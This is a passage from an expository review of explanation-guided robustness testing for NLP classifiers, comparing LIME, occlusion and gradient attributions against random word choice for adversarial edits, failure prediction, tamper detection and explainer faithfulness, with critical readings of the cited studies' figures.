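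Deletion can also change the correct label. A review that calls a film "terrible" may no longer express an opinion without that word, and LIME is more likely than chance to select such a word. Some of LIME's advantage over chance may therefore come from texts whose original label is no longer correct. Desai and colleagues did not filter the edited texts for validity.

Their main experiment replaced deletion with spelling errors, noise such as stray symbols and emojis, and synonyms from WordNet. It combined two models, four datasets, three types of edit, four numbers of edited words and two ways of choosing those words, giving 192 altered test sets. The most striking results are the largest falls in accuracy on SST2, 11.1% and 37.9%, evidently for FastText and the LSTM respectively, after edits to eight words. These falls are measured against unaltered text, so they do not show LIME's lead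 over choosing words at random. Eight words are also a large part of an 18-word review, especially as the researchers spared common words. If 37.9% means percentage points, the LSTM's accuracy fell to 51.6%, about the same as guessing at random between "positive" and "negative".

Synonyms reduced accuracy less than misspellings or noise did, and on SST2 the LSTM's accuracy rose by 4.8% as the number of replaced words increased. Desai and colleagues suggest that the synonyms may have expressed the sentiment more clearly. But they skipped any text with too few eligible words, so the sets with more edits contain longer reviews, which may have been easier to classify. Comparing LIME with random word choice at the same number of edits avoids this problem.

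### When the test can change several words

Random choice has more chances to succeed when an attack changes one word after another. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared different orders in which an attack can work through a text. At each word, the attack tried the permitted replacements and kept the one that most reduced the probability of the right answer. It stopped when the prediction changed or no words were left. One version started with the words whose deletion had the greatest effect, as occlusion would, and another took the words in random order. Both versions had the same permitted replacements, so the random order is a proper control. The table shows the results for BERT.

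| Reviews | Source of replacements | Success, occlusion order | Success, random order | Average model calls, occlusion order | Average model calls, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Word embeddings | 33.7% | 29.9% | 189 | 61 |
| Yelp | HowNet | 91.9% | 72.3% | 364 | 279 |
| Yelp | WordNet | 54.3% | 53.9% | 238 | 118 |
| Short film reviews | Word embeddings | 17.0% | 17.6% | 29 | 12 |
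| Short film reviews | HowNet | 53.6% | 48.8% | 59 | 49 |
| Short film reviews | WordNet | 54.0% | 53.4% | 40 | 24 |

The explainer's order was clearly better than random order with replacements from HowNet, another database of word meanings, at least on the longer Yelp reviews. With WordNet synonyms, the type of edit closest to the 2018 swap test, the explainer's order made almost no difference and took about twice as many model calls. Random order does well partly because the attack eventually reaches the important words anyway, and partly because it still uses the model to choose the most harmful replacement for each word.

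The attack's success also depends on the explainer. When Yoo and colleagues ranked the words by the size of the model's gradient instead, the HowNet attack on Yelp succeeded on 77.6% of reviews, much closer to the rate with random order than to the rate with occlusion.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, found that attacks using simple rules to replace words with their nearest neighbours often succeeded without querying the model. When they removed the restrictions on replacements, these attacks succeeded almost every time. An explainer can't show any advantage in such a test because there is nothing left to improve. A useful comparison needs restrictions strict enough that random choice regularly fails.

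Software-testing researchers have found a larger advantage. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) edited 174 IMDB reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. In each round, their program either replaced a word with a synonym or added a synonym after it, for example turning "promptly" into "promptly and quickly". The program picked words at random but favored those with higher scores. The control was an existing program, DeepJanus, which gives every word the same chance.

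| Choice of word | Failures after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 21% | 32% |
| SmoothGrad | 14% | 41%* | 56% |
| LIME | 11% | 60% | 76% |
| Integrated Gradients | 16% | 64% | 76% |

\* SmoothGrad had reached 31% by round 30, a rate that random choice took 90 rounds to reach.

With LIME and Integrated Gradients, the scores also determined which words could receive an added synonym, so those rows reflect both a better choice of word and a better choice of edit. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, affected only the choice of word, so its lead of 24 points after 100 rounds is the cleanest estimate of what the scores added. Chen and colleagues used a language model to check whether the edited reviews kept their original sentiment, and more than 75% passed. A fair number of the failures could still be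 invalid after so many edits.

### Explainers combined with rewriting by a language model

In August 2026, Chen and Besenk published the most thorough comparison of the group. They tested 20 configurations, combining four ways of choosing a word (Integrated Gradients, occlusion, attention and random choice) with five ways of editing the text. Two of the edits used a language model, either to remove or weaken the chosen word or to work a misleading word into the text. The other three followed simple rules, such as deleting the word or putting a misleading word at the beginning.

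Chen and Besenk tested DistilBERT, BART and two versions of Qwen2.5, one that outputs a class and one that writes its answer as text. The largest, Qwen2.5, has about 500 million parameters, so all are very small by 2026 standards. The models classified film reviews, news articles and reports submitted by users of software projects on GitHub. The main measure was the share of all edited texts that changed the prediction and passed the automatic checks of meaning and fluency, which they call verified failures.

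Occlusion worked best of three explainers in a preliminary test, so the researchers used it for the main comparison. This slightly favours the explainer, because they selected it on the same models and datasets they then used to compare it with chance. The preliminary test also included deleting the word with the most negative score, which caused far fewer failures. This lowest-scored-word control confirms that the scores were meaningful, but it doesn't show how much they improve on chance.

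The table shows the percentage of verified failures when the language model removed or weakened a word. In each cell, the figure for occlusion comes before the figure for random words.

| Dataset | Qwen, outputs a class | Qwen, writes text | DistilBERT | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2.83 / 3.35 | 1.81 / 1.36 | 2.54 / 2.28 | 2.28 / 1.85 |
| News articles | 1.96 / 1.74 | 14.42 / 12.08 | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.43 / 0.26 |
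| GitHub reports | 6.62 / 6.08 | 5.89 / 4.93 | 8.48 / 6.98 | 7.45 / 5.63 |

Occlusion led in 11 of the 12 cells, with an average of 4.63% against 3.91%. Chen and Besenk used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to assess this, which ranks the 12 differences by size, ignoring their direction. Occlusion's only loss, on film reviews, has rank 7. If occlusion made no difference, all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of wins and losses would be equally likely. The ranks of occlusion's losses add up to 7 or less in only 19 of them, and 19/4,096 is about 0.005, the p-value in the paper.

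Occlusion's advantage over random choice is probably real, although the test treats the 12 results as independent when they come from the same four models and three datasets. The advantage is also small. For every 1,000 rewritten texts, occlusion would find about 46 verified failures and random choice about 39. Trying a second random word in each text could easily find the missing failures, but it would require more rewriting.

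For insertions, occlusion and random choice did not differ significantly, averaging 2.76% and 2.67% (p = 0.25). Occlusion led in eight of the 12 comparisons, tied in one and trailed in three, all on GitHub reports.

### What the headline figure compares

According to the paper's abstract, explanation-guided testing produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as "heuristic mutation strategies". This figure mostly reflects the language model's rewriting. With occlusion, the two kinds of rewriting had verified failure rates of 4.63% and 2.76%, an average of 3.70%. The three rule-based edits had rates of 1.48%, 2.20% and 1.15%, an average of 1.61%. Dividing 3.70 by 1.61 gives 2.30.

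The 1.61% baseline matches the detailed results only if one averages the runs with occlusion and those with random words, so half of the baseline already used the explainer. The proper control for guided rewriting is the same rewriting with random words, which averaged (3.91 + 2.67)/2 = 3.29%.

| Edits | How words were chosen | Verified failures | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Half by occlusion, half at random | 1.61% | |
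| Language model | At random | 3.29% | 2.05 times |
| Language model | By occlusion | 3.70% | 1.12 times |

Switching from rules to a language model therefore doubled the number of verified failures, while switching from random choice to occlusion added about 12%.

Even the gain from the language model depends on counting failures per edited text rather than per hour. Chen and Besenk report that creating and checking one rewrite took 4.71 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds for a rule-based edit. At those speeds, an hour of rule-based edits would produce about 260 verified failures, and an hour of guided rewriting about 28. But the rule-based edits are often awkward. People who judged samples of the edits considered 74% of the texts with a removed or weakened word both fluent and true to the original label, but only 19% of those with a simple deletion.

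### How many verified failures were real

The validity filter affected the results much more than the explainer did. When a rule deleted the word that occlusion had chosen from a film review, DistilBERT changed its prediction in 17.57% of cases. Filtering reduced this rate to 1.71%, so it rejected nine out of ten apparent failures. For random deletions, the rate fell from 12.10% to 1.17%. Occlusion's lead shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about half a point, though it found roughly 1.45 times as many failures as random choice both before and after filtering.

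Chen and Besenk then compared the filter's decisions with people's judgements. Their table seems to have its headings for false positives and false negatives the wrong way round. As printed, the check of meaning has 179 true positives and 66 false positives, so 179/245, or 73%, of the accepted edits would be correct. But the paper gives 94.7%, which is 179/189 and requires 10 false positives. The result for the fluency check also matches only if the headings are exchanged. On that reading, the check of meaning did the following:

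| Decision of the entailment filter | People: label still right | People: label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 179 | 10 |
| Rejected | 66 | 42 |

People thought that 245 of these 297 edits (82%) had kept the right label. Among the edits the filter accepted, the share was 94.7%, so the filter helped, though it also discarded 66 valid edits. The fluency check helped much less, raising the share of fluent texts from 70% to 76%.

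An entailment threshold as low as 0.08 probably gave such a good result because the entailment model scores most pairs near 0 or 1, so the exact threshold matters little. A stricter threshold would still miss some bad edits, such as the one that inserts "terrible" into a favourable review, which would pass even at 0.5.

The 94.7% figure also gives limited reassurance about the few edits that changed a prediction, because it describes accepted edits in general. A model that works properly will change its prediction when an edit changes the correct label, so invalid edits should be more common among apparent failures. The filter results suggest the same. In the sample that people judged, 81% of the texts with a removed or weakened word passed both filters, compared with about 65% of such texts that changed a prediction in the main experiment.

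About 5% of all accepted edits had the wrong label, and only about 6% of the accepted texts with a removed or weakened word changed the model's prediction. Because these rates are close, a large part of the verified failures could, in the worst case, be correct responses to invalid edits. The true share is probably much lower, since the language model's edits kept the label more often than the others did. To measure it, people would have to judge the verified failures directly, as they did for Huang and colleagues.

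Invalid edits could also distort the comparison with chance, because occlusion tends to pick words such as "superb" that express a review's verdict. The results show little sign of this, since the filter accepted 66% of the prediction-changing rewrites guided by occlusion and 63% of the random ones.

### Shortcuts in news articles and software reports

Chen and Besenk examined 2,320 verified failures to see which words had caused them. Nouns and names accounted for nearly half. Chen and Besenk take this as evidence that the models rely too much on topical keywords, but nouns are common in news and software reports. To tell whether nouns caused more than their share of failures, one would have to know what share of all the words were nouns.

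Individual examples are more informative. DistilBERT changed its classification of an article about European stocks when the edit removed "(AFP)", which stands for the news agency Agence France-Presse. It also often relied on "AP" and "Reuters", apparently because agencies supplied different mixtures of topics in the training data. This is a clear case of oversensitivity, because an agency's name doesn't determine whether a story is about business or sport.

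On GitHub reports, BART often failed when the edit removed the word "bug" or "question", even if the rest of the report described an error or asked for help. It is reasonable to use the word "bug" as evidence that someone is reporting a bug, but BART couldn't recognise the same problem from an error message alone, which is all that many users provide.

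## Predicting failures from the explanation alone

In the tests described so far, an explainer chose a word, and the tester then edited the text and ran the model again. Testers can also use the explanation of an unaltered input to predict whether the model would fail if someone altered that input. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about a stadium in Florida, but the word "Florida" has an importance score near zero. A tester might guess that adding a sentence about a stadium in Texas would mislead the model. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) measured how often such guesses are right.

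### From an explanation to a prediction

One of their questions comes from HotpotQA, a dataset in which many questions require several facts: "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The passages describe Walter as a German physicist and Eyharts as a general in the French Air Force. They began with the hypothesis that the model reaches its answer by comparing the two nationalities.

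Ye and colleagues then wrote realistic altered versions. Putting either "French" or "German" in each of the two places gives four versions, including the original, and the right answer is "yes" only if both men are German. A model that gives the same answer to all four is overstable. The researchers counted the hypothesis as true if the answer changed at least once. This criterion is generous, since a model can change one answer and still get others wrong.

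The prediction uses only the explanation of the original. It adds up the importance scores of the words that the hypothesis is about:

f = Σ sᵢ, over all words i in P

Here P contains "French" and "German", and sᵢ is the score of word i. If f was above a threshold, the researchers predicted that the model's answer would change in at least one altered version. They ran the model on those versions only to check the prediction.

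They graded the predictions by accuracy and by the area under the curve (AUC), which Mihaila and colleagues used to compare explainers. Suppose f is 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for four questions, and the model changed its answer only on the second and fourth. Predicting a change when f is above 0.8 gets three of the four right, and no other threshold does better, so the accuracy is 75%. The AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a question whose answer changed has a higher f than one whose answer didn't. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is also 75%.

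A second group of HotpotQA questions describes a person instead of naming them. One such question asks what government position a woman held and identifies her only by a film role. A model may ignore the description and look for any government position. Ye and colleagues calculated what share of the question's total importance fell on its main part ("what government position") and predicted that the model would fail when this share was high. To test the prediction, two of them each added a sentence to the passage that answered only the main part, such as one about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state.

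The third group was 276 SQuAD questions with Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. The researchers added up the scores of the proper nouns and numbers in each question, such as "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". They predicted that when the total was high, the model would withstand every distractor, because distractors change those words. This fits Mudrakarta and colleagues' finding that distractors succeeded less often when they lacked an important noun.

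### Scores for pairs of words

One HotpotQA question is whether two films are both documentaries. A RoBERTa model correctly answered "yes". Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both passages, which suggests that the model's answer depended on both words. But when Ye and colleagues changed either or both of them to "romance", the model still answered "yes".

A single score per word is a poor fit for reading comprehension because the task is to connect a question with a passage. "Documentary" might score highly because the model compares the two films, or merely because the word also occurs in the question. A pairwise importance score, sᵢⱼ, measures how much the connection between words i and j contributed to the answer, and f is the sum of the scores of all pairs that include at least one word in P. Pairs that included "documentary" had low scores, which correctly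 suggested that changing the word would not matter.

The pairwise method that Ye and colleagues proposed applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to attention weights, which connect pairs of positions in the text. For the weights A in one layer of the network, it computes

score = A × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

where F is the model's output and α scales the weights from zero to their actual values. The multiplication is done separately for each weight. Adding the results over all layers gives sᵢⱼ. Unlike a raw attention weight, this score depends on how the output responds when the weight changes.

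An earlier method scaled the weights in all layers at once. Ye and colleagues objected that attention in the upper layers depends on what the lower layers compute, so scaling all the layers together can distort the gradients. They scaled one layer at a time and let the model compute the others as usual.

### How accurate the predictions were

The table gives accuracy followed by AUC, both in percent. The first row shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

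| Basis of the prediction | HotpotQA, yes/no (50 cases) | HotpotQA, indirect (50 cases) | SQuAD with distractors (276 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common outcome | 52.0 / – | 56.0 / – | 52.1 / – |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 / 49.8 | 66.0 / 65.9 | 58.3 / 57.8 |
| LIME | 72.0 / 73.6 | 74.0 / 71.4 | 67.7 / 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 / 70.5 | 76.0 / 75.0 | 65.9 / 68.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 / 75.2 | 72.0 / 77.9 | 61.6 / 61.1 |
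| Pairs, all layers at once | 66.0 / 63.6 | 72.0 / 79.1 | 69.4 / 72.5 |
| Pairs, one layer at a time | 84.0 / 87.9 | 78.0 / 81.7 | 70.0 / 72.1 |

The explanations contained information that the model's confidence did not. On SQuAD, LIME had an AUC more than ten points higher than confidence did, and 276 cases are enough to take such a gap seriously.

The accuracy figures are too optimistic, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize accuracy on the same cases they used for evaluation. On the yes/no questions, for example, confidence had an AUC of 49.8%, no better than guessing, yet its best threshold reached 64% accuracy. AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it is the safer figure to compare.

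Pairwise scores have a clear advantage only on the yes/no questions. Even there, the gap between 84% and 72% is six questions out of 50, although Ye and colleagues report that it is statistically significant. On SQuAD, their method was right on about six more of the 276 questions than LIME, and the older pairwise method had a slightly higher AUC. Another pairwise method, Archipelago, which hides most of the text, reached only 56% on the yes/no questions, well below LIME.

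The explanations did not reveal failures caused by reordering paragraphs. When Ye and colleagues changed the order, the model often gave a different answer, perhaps because it had learned that the answer tends to be in the first paragraph. They acknowledge that current explainers cannot reveal this. A score for "German" shows that the word mattered, but not whether it would have mattered in another position. With this method, a tester can therefore predict only failures they have already thought of and can connect to particular words.

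### Learning the warning signs from examples

A program can learn which patterns of scores accompany mistakes, instead of a person choosing the relevant words by hand. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) added up LIME's scores for each part of speech, separately for the question and the passage. They trained a classifier on 500 examples to predict from these totals whether a RoBERTa model's answer was right. They tested it on other examples, so the results do not depend on a threshold fitted to the test cases, and repeated this with 20 random splits of the data.

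On SQuAD questions with distractors, the classifier was 70.3% accurate with LIME's scores and 63.6% without them. Its ranking of the questions was more useful than its yes-or-no predictions. The model's average F1 was 92.3 on the quarter of questions the classifier ranked safest, compared with 82.9 when the classifier had no LIME scores.

The benefit was much smaller on two datasets not designed to mislead models. LIME raised the classifier's accuracy from 71.2% to 72.0% on TriviaQA and from 64.7% to 65.7% on HotpotQA. This is probably because distractors cause one recurring kind of mistake, while models get ordinary questions wrong in many ways. The SQuAD task was also easier than the earlier study's, because Ye and Durrett explained text that already contained the distractor. Their classifier detects when an answer is probably wrong, not when a correct answer would change.

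An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without correctly describing its cause. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on artificial tasks that more than one rule could solve perfectly. From attention patterns on ordinary inputs, they successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar ones. Yet when they disabled parts of the networks, some of the patterns that predicted a rule turned out to suppress it. The study is a proof of concept on simple tasks.

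### Whether explanations help people predict a model

People may use explanations more flexibly than a formula does. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 students who had taken computer science or statistics courses. The students gave 2,166 responses, predicting how classifiers would label film reviews and tabular personal data.

In the test closest to the swap test, students saw a review, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the review. They guessed the model's prediction for the edited version, then guessed again after seeing an explanation of the original prediction. In the other test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new ones, before and after seeing explanations for those 16. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that students could not do well just by giving the correct label or assuming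 that an edit had no effect.

Across both tests, LIME improved the students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the tables but by only 0.99 points on film reviews. The 95% confidence interval for film reviews runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the true effect could be useful or harmful. On edited inputs, the only significant gain, 9.53 points, came from a method that shows a similar training example. This gain and LIME's gain on the tables were the only significant results in Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons. About one would be expected by chance, so neither is very secure.

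One example shows why it is difficult to predict failures from an explanation alone. The classifier judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. An automatic edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME had given each of the changed words a weight below 0.04, so students had no reason to expect this. Even perfect scores for the original sentence could not have covered "devoid", which was not in it. An importance score describes a word's contribution to the current prediction, but replacing the word with a synonym may have a very different effect from replacing it with an antonym.

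The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME received the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78 out of 7, although its measured benefit was negligible. Across all methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better from explanations they rated more highly. A tester should therefore check an explainer's predictions against the model, however convincing the explanations seem.

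Replacing the students with language models would make larger tests affordable, but Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the language models mostly solve the task themselves. Given only the class names and no information about the classifier's behaviour, they matched more than 70% of its predictions on several datasets. Since the classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, they must have made at least 40% of its mistakes themselves. LIME's explanations slightly improved the results for three of the four language models. The explanations may have contained little useful information, or the language models may not have used it.

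### Spotting texts that someone has already altered

Importance scores may also reveal that an input has been tampered with. *ML-LOO* (2019) reports that changes to an image too small to see could drastically alter its importance scores, and uses this to detect altered images. For text, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) combines importance scores with a measure of how unstable the model's internal representation is.

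Their program finds the 20 words with the largest gradients and hides them one at a time. For each word k, it computes

sₖ = 1 − cos(e, eₖ)

where e is the vector that the model computes for the whole text and eₖ is the vector with word k hidden. A small network then examines the importance scores and the values of sₖ in their original order and decides whether someone altered the text. Tuck and Verma trained it on labelled examples of successful attacks.

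They included a control that chose words at random. The average sₖ was 1.93 times as high in altered texts as in unaltered ones when gradients chose the words, and 1.88 times as high when the words were random. The instability was therefore spread across the text and could be found almost as well without an explainer. The explainer did help the final detector, whose accuracy averaged 88.5% with gradients and 77.5% with random words over the 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model. Part of this gain may come from the gradient scores rather than the choice of words, because the random version gave every chosen word the same score.

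Half of the test texts were altered, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. If only one text in 100 were altered and the detector classified 88.5% of each kind correctly, only about 7% of its warnings would be right. Detection is also less accurate on attacks that weren't in the training data. A detector trained on misspellings had an F1 of 94.3% on misspellings but 64.9% on word substitutions generated with BERT.

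Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, looked for shifts in the importance of a language model's layers instead of its words. The study is mainly about compressed models, but they made this measurement on uncompressed versions of LLaMA-2, some of them fine-tuned for mathematics or programming. The importance of layer i is

aᵢ = ‖(∂ℓ/∂hᵢ) hᵢ‖

where hᵢ is the layer's output and ℓ is the model's loss, a measure of its error. This estimates how much the loss would change without the layer's output. The shift is the absolute difference between aᵢ for the original text and aᵢ for the altered one. On average over three tasks, it was largest in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, in all eight models.

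A large shift did not mean that a model was fragile. The table compares the embedding layer's shift with the accuracy lost on altered texts in an entailment task, for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

| LLaMA-2 version | Shift, 7B | Accuracy lost, 7B | Shift, 13B | Accuracy lost, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.523 | 4.7 points | 0.007 | 6.8 points |
| Chat | 0.721 | 17.7 points | 0.009 | 31.4 points |
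| Base, fine-tuned for mathematics | 0.112 | 9.5 points | 0.020 | 24.6 points |
| Base, fine-tuned for programming | 0.373 | 1.7 points | 0.020 | 28.0 points |

In every row, the smaller model had a much larger shift but lost less accuracy. The shifts may not be comparable between models, since the measure does not adjust for differences in the scale of their losses and gradients. Asante and colleagues used the measure to compare layers within a model, which avoids that problem. The measure also cannot predict failures in advance, because it requires both the original and the altered text.

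### Choosing which inputs to test

As in the swap test, an explainer rarely saves computation here, but it can save people the work of writing and checking altered texts. A tester with 1,000 questions and time to write distractors for 100 could choose the 100 questions whose names and numbers have the lowest scores. Judging by the SQuAD results, this should find more failures than choosing questions at random.

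The same results rule out using explanations to certify that a model is robust. Even with the most favourable threshold, the best method was wrong on about 83 of the 276 SQuAD questions. A tester who examines only the questions with worrying scores also won't learn how often the others fail. Some of the 100 questions examined should therefore be a random sample of those the explainer ranked as safe.

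## When the explainer misleads

A test that edits the word the explainer scores highest assumes that the model relies on that word. If the model hardly uses it, the answer stays the same after the edit, and a fragile model looks robust. This is the main objection to testing models with explanation methods. There is evidence that explainers' scores can misrepresent what the model used, change when nothing important has changed, or favour certain words and positions.

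### What remains after deleting the low-scoring words

An explanation is faithful if its scores reflect what the model used. Deleting the words that a faithful explanation scores lowest should leave the ones the model needs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried this on three models, including DrQA, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their program repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring word of a SQuAD question and recalculated the scores, for as long as DrQA gave exactly the same answer.

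DrQA answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly, with a confidence of 0.78. When the program reduced the question to the single word "did", DrQA gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The program reduced SQuAD questions to an average of 2.27 words.

Basaj and colleagues had found similarly short questions with LIME, but Feng and colleagues also tested people. Crowdworkers scored 80.6% F1 on the original questions and 31.7% on the shortened ones. Another group split almost evenly when choosing between each shortened question and one with the same number of words removed at random, which suggests that the words supposedly most important to DrQA looked nearly arbitrary to people.

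In one of their examples, the fault lay with the model rather than the explainer. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage named one practice site for the Broncos and another for the Panthers. "Broncos" had the lowest score of any word. After the program deleted it, a person could not have known which team the question meant, but DrQA gave the same answer with about the same confidence, so the low score was accurate.

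Retraining supports this reading. Feng and colleagues trained DrQA to be uncertain about the shortened questions, and its answer then changed at an average length of 4.97 words, up from 2.27. Its accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. The explainer was the same, so the model must have caused at least part of the problem.

Each score describes only the effect of changing one word while the others stay in place. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" had the highest score, but it had the lowest after the program deleted one unimportant word. A ranking for the full question can therefore be a poor guide to which words matter after several are deleted.

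### Measuring faithfulness

Nobody knows in advance which words a neural network uses, so most tests of faithfulness delete words and watch the output. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, discuss two common measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top words)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 95% probability of being favourable. That probability falls to 40% without the word "superb", and to 90% when "superb" is the only word left. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the word, 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only that word, 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A good explainer should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

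Both measures delete words, and a model may behave oddly on the broken text that results. They also favour explainers that work by deleting words, because such explainers measure nearly the same thing. Manna and Sett proposed a different test, which edits a text until the model's prediction changes and then checks whether the explanation changes too. They score the difference as (1 − τ)/2, where τ is the correlation between the explainer's word rankings before and after the edit. The result is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones. The table shows results for BERT on short film reviews, and the edits in the last column are word substitutions.

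| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Change in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The plain gradient beats gradient × input on both deletion measures but does much worse on the new test. The signs of the scores may partly explain this. When the prediction changes from "positive" to "negative", a word like "superb" goes from supporting the prediction to opposing it, so signed scores tend to reverse. An explainer that reports only the size of a word's effect would look insensitive even if it were accurate. LIME and SHAP do well on all three measures, but for a tester who has to choose between the other two, the better choice depends on the measure.

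### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around the problem by giving models a shortcut that they had designed themselves. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Choose two marker words that never occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert one marker into each copy at random, and set the label to match the marker, whatever the text says.
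3. Train one model on the original data plus these copies, and another on the original data alone.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain a marker.
5. Check whether each explainer ranks the marker first.

The researchers also planted two shortcuts that each depend on two words. In one, a marker determines the label only if another special word is present. In the other, the order of the two markers determines the label. They trained BERT and LSTM models on two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments.

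Models trained on data with the shortcut scored at least 99.7% on every set of marked texts, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The marker was thus the only useful clue in these texts, and a faithful explainer should rank it at the top. If an explainer ranks the words of a two-word shortcut first and fourth, only half of the shortcut is in the top two places, and a tester would have to edit four words to reach all of it.

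Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of the explainers did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Results could also depend on settings such as whether the explainer used the model's probabilities or its raw scores, and which empty input Integrated Gradients started from. In an ordinary review without a planted shortcut, one gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. The swap test would therefore replace "eastwood" or leave it alone depending only on which explainer the tester chose.

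A planted marker should be unusually easy to find, since it determines the label perfectly and has no other meaning. An explainer that misses it is a poor choice for finding keywords, but one that finds it may still miss a natural shortcut, such as the rating "7 / 10" in a film review. BERT models can learn to rely on such a rating and ignore most of the review, even though the parts of the rating mean little separately.

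Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explainers help users who don't know which shortcut to look for. The explainers were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background in an image. Some also indicated that a model was using a shortcut when it was not. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explainers may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

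This problem is less serious for the swap test, because nobody has to recognise the shortcut. A program replaces the top word, even if it looks irrelevant, and checks the model's answer. But if the explainer gives a high score to a word the model doesn't use, the program wastes an edit on it.

### Explanations that change too easily

LIME deletes words at random, so its scores can differ from one run to the next. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this on BERT and two related models by varying the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 while keeping the text the same. For descriptions of medical symptoms, the resulting explanations were on average 84% similar to the one from the default 5,000 samples. For IMDB film reviews, which are much longer, the average was only 71.5%. The similarity measure gives the most weight to the top-ranked words.

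They then looked for small edits that would change the explanation without changing the prediction or altering the top-scoring words in the text. In one description of symptoms, they replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The model still predicted peptic ulcers, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking.

On IMDB, 72% to 75% of the top five words stayed in the top five after such edits. Even without edits, LIME's random sampling reduced the share to 82% or 83%, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect of the edits would have occurred anyway. The swap test needs only the top word, which may be more stable than the top five, and its result changes little if two words with almost equal scores change places.

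In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) edited 872 short film reviews and found that small changes could substantially alter the Integrated Gradients explanation for up to 86% of them while RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same. However, the 86% comes from misspelling the top-scoring word, so it is unsurprising that the scores change, as Atmakuri and colleagues acknowledge.

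| Edit | Reviews with a large change in explanation |
|---|---|
| Misspelling the top word | 86.0% |
| Synonyms | 67.1% |
| Different word forms, such as another tense | 39.5% |
| Deleting low-scoring words | 32.1% |

The other figures are also higher than we would expect from ordinary edits, because a program searched for the changes that disturbed the explanation most. Deleting just the lowest-scoring word caused a large change in only 7% of reviews.

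Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, used typing errors and other everyday changes instead of searching for the worst case. They calculated occlusion scores for six models on three datasets, making 64,800 comparisons in all. The top-scoring word changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, but in 12.5% for four text-generating models from the Qwen and Llama families. The table shows how much the rate depended on the edit.

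| Edit | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Reordering words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | About 3% | About 2% |

There are reasons to doubt these results, which seem to favour the generative models. RoBERTa kept the same label on practically every altered text, although some texts had lost a fifth of their words. By contrast, deleting even one random word from short reviews made Desai and colleagues' LSTM less accurate. RoBERTa may have kept its labels because it gave every text the same one. In that case, it would have looked perfectly consistent, and its importance scores would have been little more than noise. The paper does not report the models' accuracy, which would settle the question.

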